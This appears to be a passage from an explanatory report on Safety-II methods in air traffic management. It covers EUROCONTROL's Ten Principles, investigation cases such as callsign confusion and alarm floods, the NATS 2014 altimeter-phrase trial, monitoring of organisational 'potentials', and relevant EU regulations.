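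Studying everyday work also takes time. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that an organisation must treat reflection as a legitimate use of working hours, and they admit that pressure to cut costs makes this harder. A department with little time to spare could begin with three SECA interviews a month on a single topic, such as handovers in one group of sectors, and fix one problem before starting on another.

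### How many providers do this, and whether it works

Shorrock estimated in 2020 that safety specialists spend about 90% of their time on unwanted events and the work leading up to them. This is an informed guess based on his contacts with practitioners in many countries. Much of that time goes to incident investigations, which regulations require air navigation service providers to carry out. Rodriguez de la Flor wrote in the same issue of HindSight that only a few providers had practical methods for studying normal work.

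There is little later evidence of take-up. NATS was still running D2D in 2021. The *Global Human Performance Management Survey Report* (2023) from CANSO, the trade association for ANSPs, found that many providers had adopted CANSO's 2019 standard for managing human performance, but that there was "room for growth". Human performance management also includes matters such as fatigue, so adopting the standard does not show that a provider studies ordinary shifts. Neither source gives a newer figure than Shorrock's.

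Cooper argues that nobody knows whether the methods improve safety. His critique, which appeared online in 2020 and in a journal issue in 2022, treats Safety-II and two related movements as a single "New-View". He calls its principles "untested propositions", says it has no practical methods of its own, and found no peer-reviewed evidence that it reduces incidents or injuries. Cooper describes the article as a position paper, so it is not a systematic review of the evidence.

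The complaint about methods is a weak objection to the white paper, which says that familiar methods will often do. SECA came later and was designed for studying normal work, though it consists of interviews and coding familiar to social scientists. Cooper is also wrong to portray resilience engineering as repeatedly testing a system's limits until something fails. Hollnagel and colleagues do not recommend this, and they tell readers to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure".

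His point about evidence is much stronger. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) partly answer it in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*. They agree that safety research has made too little empirical progress, but they apply this criticism to the whole field, and they want researchers to describe work carefully before prescribing changes to it. By that standard, the skyguide survey and the SECA interviews are worthwhile even without a fall in incidents. However, a safety manager asking for money will have to show more than a good description of the work.

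The provider reports show that controllers will talk about departures from procedure, and that observers can find problems that investigators had missed. But most were written by people who had developed or run the methods themselves. Licu and Patriarca, for example, co-wrote both the 2022 SECA paper and the 2025 application. ENAIRE's 80% is the only before-and-after figure for a particular survey, and it comes from one tower.

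A provider with several towers could run a fairer test at little extra expense by surveying them in random order, two every six months, and comparing the towers already surveyed with those still waiting. Any one tower would probably have too few occurrences to show whether the survey made a difference, so observers at both groups of towers would also need to record something more frequent, such as whether controllers look at the runway before clearing an aircraft onto it.

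## How to use the ideas when investigating events and planning changes

Safety-II will make little practical difference unless it helps safety departments investigate incidents and assess changes. EUROCONTROL's August 2014 white paper, *Systems Thinking for Safety: Moving towards Safety-II*, offers ten principles for doing this. Shorrock, Leonhardt and Licu, who had all worked on the 2013 paper, wrote it with Christoph Peters. Controllers, managers and investigators contributed cases from their own work.

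### The Ten Principles and the learning cards

The foundation of the principles is "system focus", which means considering safety in the context of the whole system instead of one person, part or event. The principles fall into four groups.

| Group | Principle | What an investigator or manager should do |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1. Field expert involvement | Bring the people who do the work into the analysis and the choice of remedies, as well as the interviews. |
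| People | 2. Local rationality | Find out what each person knew, wanted and was attending to at the time. |
| People | 3. Just culture | Start by assuming good intent, and avoid phrases such as "the controller failed to". |
| Conditions | 4. Demand and pressure | Find out how much work arrives, when, and how predictably. |
| Conditions | 5. Resources and constraints | Check whether staff, equipment and information are adequate, and whether the rules suit the work. |
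| Behaviour | 6. Interactions and flows | Follow the work from start to finish across departments, looking for whatever holds it up. |
| Behaviour | 7. Trade-offs | Ask how people balance efficiency against thoroughness, and what pushes them one way or the other. |
| Behaviour | 8. Performance variability | Learn how much the same task varies, and separate useful variation from unwanted variation. |
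| Outcomes | 9. Emergence | Look at the wider system before digging for a cause, and expect effects that nobody planned. |
| Outcomes | 10. Equivalence | Treat an incident as a chance to study ordinary work, since success and failure both come from it. |

Principles 7 to 10 come largely from the 2013 paper, but the later paper treats variability more carefully. It states that constraints are needed for stability and that some variability is unwanted, for example when staff are tired or lack a skill.

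The 2014 paper gives much more space to the people who do the work, called "field experts". EUROCONTROL observes that their part tends to shrink as an investigation proceeds. Nearly all can report an event, but fewer help to explain it, and fewer still help to analyse it or propose improvements. A department could go through its last ten investigations and note the stage at which controllers stopped taking part.

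The material on demand and flow draws on the management writer John Seddon, who distinguishes "value demand", the work an organisation wants, from "failure demand", the work it creates by not doing something properly the first time. If technicians make a temporary repair because a spare part is missing, the second repair is failure demand. A department can count these repeat jobs even in a month without incidents, so they provide one of the graded measures that the 2013 paper lacked. Seddon's advice to design work around the customer suits air traffic control less well, because controllers often have to refuse one pilot's request so that other aircraft stay safe.

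EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking Learning Cards* (2014) put the foundation and each principle on a card, with practical advice on the back, for use in workshops. A companion set, EUROCONTROL's *Safety Learning Cards* (2015), covers factors that may help explain an event or an ordinary situation. The factors fall into five groups: personnel, interaction with the environment, equipment, contextual factors, and communications involving the engineers and technicians who look after the equipment. An investigator can use the cards to prompt interview questions, then lay them on a table to show how the factors affect one another.

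The second set of cards is easy to misuse, because a team in a hurry could tick off factors one by one and end up with the kind of list of separate causes that the white papers criticise. EUROCONTROL tells users to concentrate on the interactions between cards, and says some of the methods it recommends alongside them need training or a specialist's help.

### Investigating an event

Thomas Jaekel, a safety manager at the DFS centre in Karlsruhe, contributed a case to the 2014 paper that shows what local rationality adds. Two aircraft with almost identical callsigns were in the same high-level sector. One was due to descend to a nearby airport, and the other was cruising to a destination more than a thousand miles away. The controller meant to send the first aircraft to the sector below but used the second one's callsign, and the second pilot changed frequency.

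The controller in the lower sector was expecting the first aircraft and needed it to descend to solve a conflict with other traffic. When an aircraft with a similar callsign called on the radio, the controller cleared it to descend. The pilot asked to stay at the cruising level, but the controller replied that the aircraft was at a different level and had to descend. The pilot complied, and the controllers then had to turn the other aircraft out of the way.

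Jaekel asks why the clearance made sense to the controller, whereas someone looking for errors would find several here and might recommend more care with callsigns. The call fitted the controller's plan perfectly, and the second aircraft was never supposed to enter that sector. Controllers depend on such expectations to work quickly, so telling them to expect less would not help. Asking how airlines allocate callsigns, a topic with its own entry on the 2015 cards, would be more useful. An investigator should also ask what would prompt a controller to check an aircraft's identity when a pilot disagrees, because the pilot's objection was a clear warning.

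SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, reproduces a worked example from the 2014 paper under the title *Principles in Action*. In the example, engineers at a monitoring position occasionally miss important alarms. An investigator could establish that an alarm appeared on the screen, the procedure required a response, and the engineer did not respond. The investigator would then blame a lapse of attention and recommend a reminder or retraining.

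An investigator using the Ten Principles starts with the number and pattern of alarms. Many need no response, and during a flood they arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. The investigator then looks at resources and finds that the training does not cover floods, the written procedure is unrealistic during one, and the alarm list is awkward to use. Interactions between pieces of equipment set off more alarms while the engineer is still working through the first ones. The engineer has to choose which alarms to examine properly, and usually chooses well.

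This suggests remedies beyond a reminder, such as removing alarms that require no action, grouping those with a common source, and practising how to handle alarm floods in training. However, the scenario is invented, and it assumes what a real investigator would have to find out. A department should compare how often engineers miss important alarms during floods with how often they miss them in quiet periods. If the rates are similar, reducing the floods will not solve the problem, and the investigator should look again at the display or at how the engineers share the work.

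### A change that removed a safeguard

The best-documented air traffic example of a planned change going wrong comes from NATS in the UK. Near an airport, pilots set their altimeters to the local air pressure. Above a set height, which is 6,000 feet around London, they switch to a standard setting of 1013 hectopascals so that all aircraft measure height from the same reference. If the local pressure is 983 hectopascals and a pilot forgets to switch, the aircraft will climb 900 feet too high, which is most of the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers normally keep between aircraft.

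Foster and colleagues describe how this happened during a storm on 28 October 2013. After a Boeing 747 abandoned its second attempt to land at Heathrow, its pilots did not change the setting as they climbed. The 747 came within 1.7 nautical miles and 500 feet of another aircraft, when the rules required three miles or 1,000 feet. A cluster of similar height errors followed during a long spell of low pressure that winter, and managers felt they had to act.

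On 20 February 2014, NATS introduced a temporary operating instruction that required controllers to add the words "standard pressure setting" when clearing an aircraft to climb above the switching height, whenever the local pressure was below 1000 hectopascals. NATS had put the change through its usual hazard assessment and planned a three-month trial, but time was short and few front-line controllers had helped to develop the instruction.

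Controllers filed nine reports in the first few days. Many pilots had not taken in the written notice about the change and did not understand the phrase. They also left it out when repeating the clearance, so controllers had to ask again. Some exchanges became heated, and all took up time on a crowded frequency. When spoken quickly, the phrase could sound like "route direct Detling", an instruction to fly to a reporting point near London, and one aircraft left its route because of this.

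By requiring controllers to say the same thing to every pilot, the instruction also removed a safeguard that managers did not know about. On low-pressure days, controllers had already been giving extra reminders, such as "altimeter setting 1013" when another aircraft was above, to pilots who seemed likely to need them. They had chosen the wording and timing to suit the pilot and the traffic.

By the end of the first week, NATS had decided that the instruction was unsustainable, and it cancelled the trial. It then issued a safety notice that described the techniques already in use and let controllers choose among them. Safety specialists at NATS also drew a map of the people, equipment and procedures involved, with arrows showing how they influenced one another. The map showed that the new phrase was connected to the altimeter setting only very indirectly, and that the airlines' cockpit procedures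 had a stronger connection to it.

The case supports the advice to study ordinary work before changing it. A few hours listening to controllers on a low-pressure day would probably have revealed the existing reminders, and trying the phrase on some pilots might have exposed the confusion. However, the conventional reporting system caught the problem within days. Foster and colleagues do not give figures for height errors before and after the safety notice, so the study shows that the instruction caused harm but not that its replacement worked better. Foster, who works for NATS, did the main analysis in hindsight.

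He has since tried to find such problems in advance. *Progress Towards the Prediction of Adaption* (Foster, Plant and McIlroy, 2024) describes interview questions for the start of a hazard assessment. An assessor asks controllers how they handle the task now, which informal strategies they rely on, and how the change might affect them. The answers feed into the provider's existing risk assessment, so the provider doesn't have to retrain everyone in a new method.

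In a pilot test, one controller used the questions on a fictitious drone procedure with deliberate flaws. The controller listed ten possible hazards, which covered five of the six in the model answer. The controller noticed an ambiguity that people usually overlook, but missed a hazard that trainees generally find. The test cannot show whether the questions helped, because it had only one participant and nobody did the task without them. Foster and colleagues planned a better test, in which controllers hired after 2014 would assess the old temporary instruction as if it were new.

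### Following a change over time

Some effects of a change develop too slowly to show up in an assessment or the first week of reports. *The Systemic Potentials Management*, a 2021 EUROCONTROL white paper by Hollnagel, Leonhardt and Licu, proposes a way to track them. The paper came out of the Weak Signals project and compares the method to time-lapse photography, in which pictures taken at long intervals reveal movement too slow to see.

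The "potentials" are four things an organisation must be able to do if it is to work well in expected and unexpected conditions:

- respond to what happens;
- monitor what could soon require a response;
- learn from what has happened, including what went well;
- anticipate developments further ahead.

The importance of each ability varies with the job. A controller guiding aircraft through a sector depends most on responding and monitoring, while a long-term planner relies more on learning and anticipating.

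Hollnagel and his co-authors ask a question only if they know how to use the answer, so they reject questions such as "how high is your potential for learning?" Instead, they break each potential into specific statements for staff to agree or disagree with. They prefer "There are sufficient resources to write reports" to "The organisation learns from reported events", which is too vague, because if most staff disagree with the more specific statement, a manager knows where to start.

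The department needs to ask background questions, such as why the organisation prepared for certain events and not others, only once. It puts the rest to the same small group every three to six months. It then plots the scores for each potential on a radar chart, a diagram with one spoke per question, and compares the shape with earlier ones. Hollnagel and his co-authors advise against using the scores as an external benchmark.

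The white paper gives the example of an arrival manager, software that works out an efficient flow of aircraft to a runway. It should leave controllers more time for other work, but they may gradually lose their skill at sequencing arrivals themselves. The white paper suggests starting with questions about responding and monitoring, such as whether the software reacts fast enough, whether the arrangements for a partial or total failure are adequate, and whether anyone regularly revises the indicators used to follow its performance. These questions should first be asked when training begins, before the software goes live, and then every few months, ideally for a couple of years or until the answers settle.

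A department would have to rewrite many of these questions before using them. Some, such as "Who is responsible for maintaining the list?", cannot be answered on a scale of agreement. None of the published examples is directly about whether controllers can still sequence arrivals without the software, though the paper raises the danger of lost skills. The scores are opinions, and people may grow more comfortable with a system while becoming worse at working without it. An occasional simulator session with the arrival manager switched off would check whether controllers have kept the skill. The white paper uses made-up values in its charts and reports no trial at a provider.

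### What European rules require

Two EU regulations govern most of this work. One of them, Regulation 376/2014, covers reporting. Staff must report specified types of occurrence within 72 hours, and their organisation must analyse the reports and follow them up, in principle within three months where it finds a safety risk. There must also be a voluntary reporting system for other events and for anything a person sees as an actual or potential hazard. The whole process starts from something that has gone wrong or might go wrong.

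The regulation also protects people who report occurrences, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. This protection may not extend to a controller who mentions a habitual shortcut in an interview about ordinary work, so the provider's own interview rules need to cover that case.

Regulation 2017/373 sets the requirements for safety management in air traffic services. Providers must look for hazards through a combination of reactive, proactive and predictive methods, which can include observation and interviews. When they change something, they must assess the equipment, procedures and people affected, along with their interactions with the rest of the system, and say how they will monitor the result. Those interactions are hard to assess well without knowing how people actually work, but a provider could satisfy the rule on paper by describing work-as-imagined. Neither regulation explicitly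 requires anyone to study what goes right.

SESAR's researchers went further in guidance for the programme's own projects, asking teams designing a new system to explore with controllers how they do the work now, how conditions vary and what trade-offs they make. This is close to what was needed in the NATS case, but it is guidance for development projects and does not bind a provider changing a local procedure.

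### The health service version, and choosing among the principles

People outside aviation have also adapted the Ten Principles. In March 2016, fifteen people from primary care and patient safety in Scotland's National Health Service (NHS) spent a day testing them on healthcare cases, with Shorrock as one of the leaders. Two rounds of online surveys followed, and in 2017 another 32 people, mostly experienced doctors who review colleagues' work, helped refine the wording. This work produced six principles called Systems Thinking for Everyday Work. The new set keeps the system focus and merges several of the other principles. For example, it combines demand with resources and constraints, and just culture with understanding why decisions made sense.

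The team tried the new version at a general practice where a recently appointed pharmacist had not reduced the doctors' workload as much as hoped. The team asked the people involved, rather than taking the obvious step of adding training or a target, and learned that the pharmacist was torn between working quickly and checking each patient's medicines thoroughly. The practice gave pharmacists access to hospital prescribing records, loosened its protocols and moved some tasks to quieter days. These changes are sensible, but there are no before-and-after figures, and the exercise did not establish that the principles improve performance.

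One reason for the simpler version was that front-line teams find methods such as FRAM and Leveson's STAMP hard to use without training. EUROCONTROL says that the ten original principles "do not comprise a method", and refers readers to FRAM, STAMP and others for the analysis itself. Two competent investigators could therefore apply all ten principles to the same event and make different recommendations.

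In the alarm example, the principle about demand suggests reducing the number of alarms, the one about resources suggests adding staff or improving the display, and the one about trade-offs suggests setting clearer priorities. The principles don't rank these options or give their cost, so the department has to choose, preferably with the engineers, and then check whether the engineers miss fewer important alarms.
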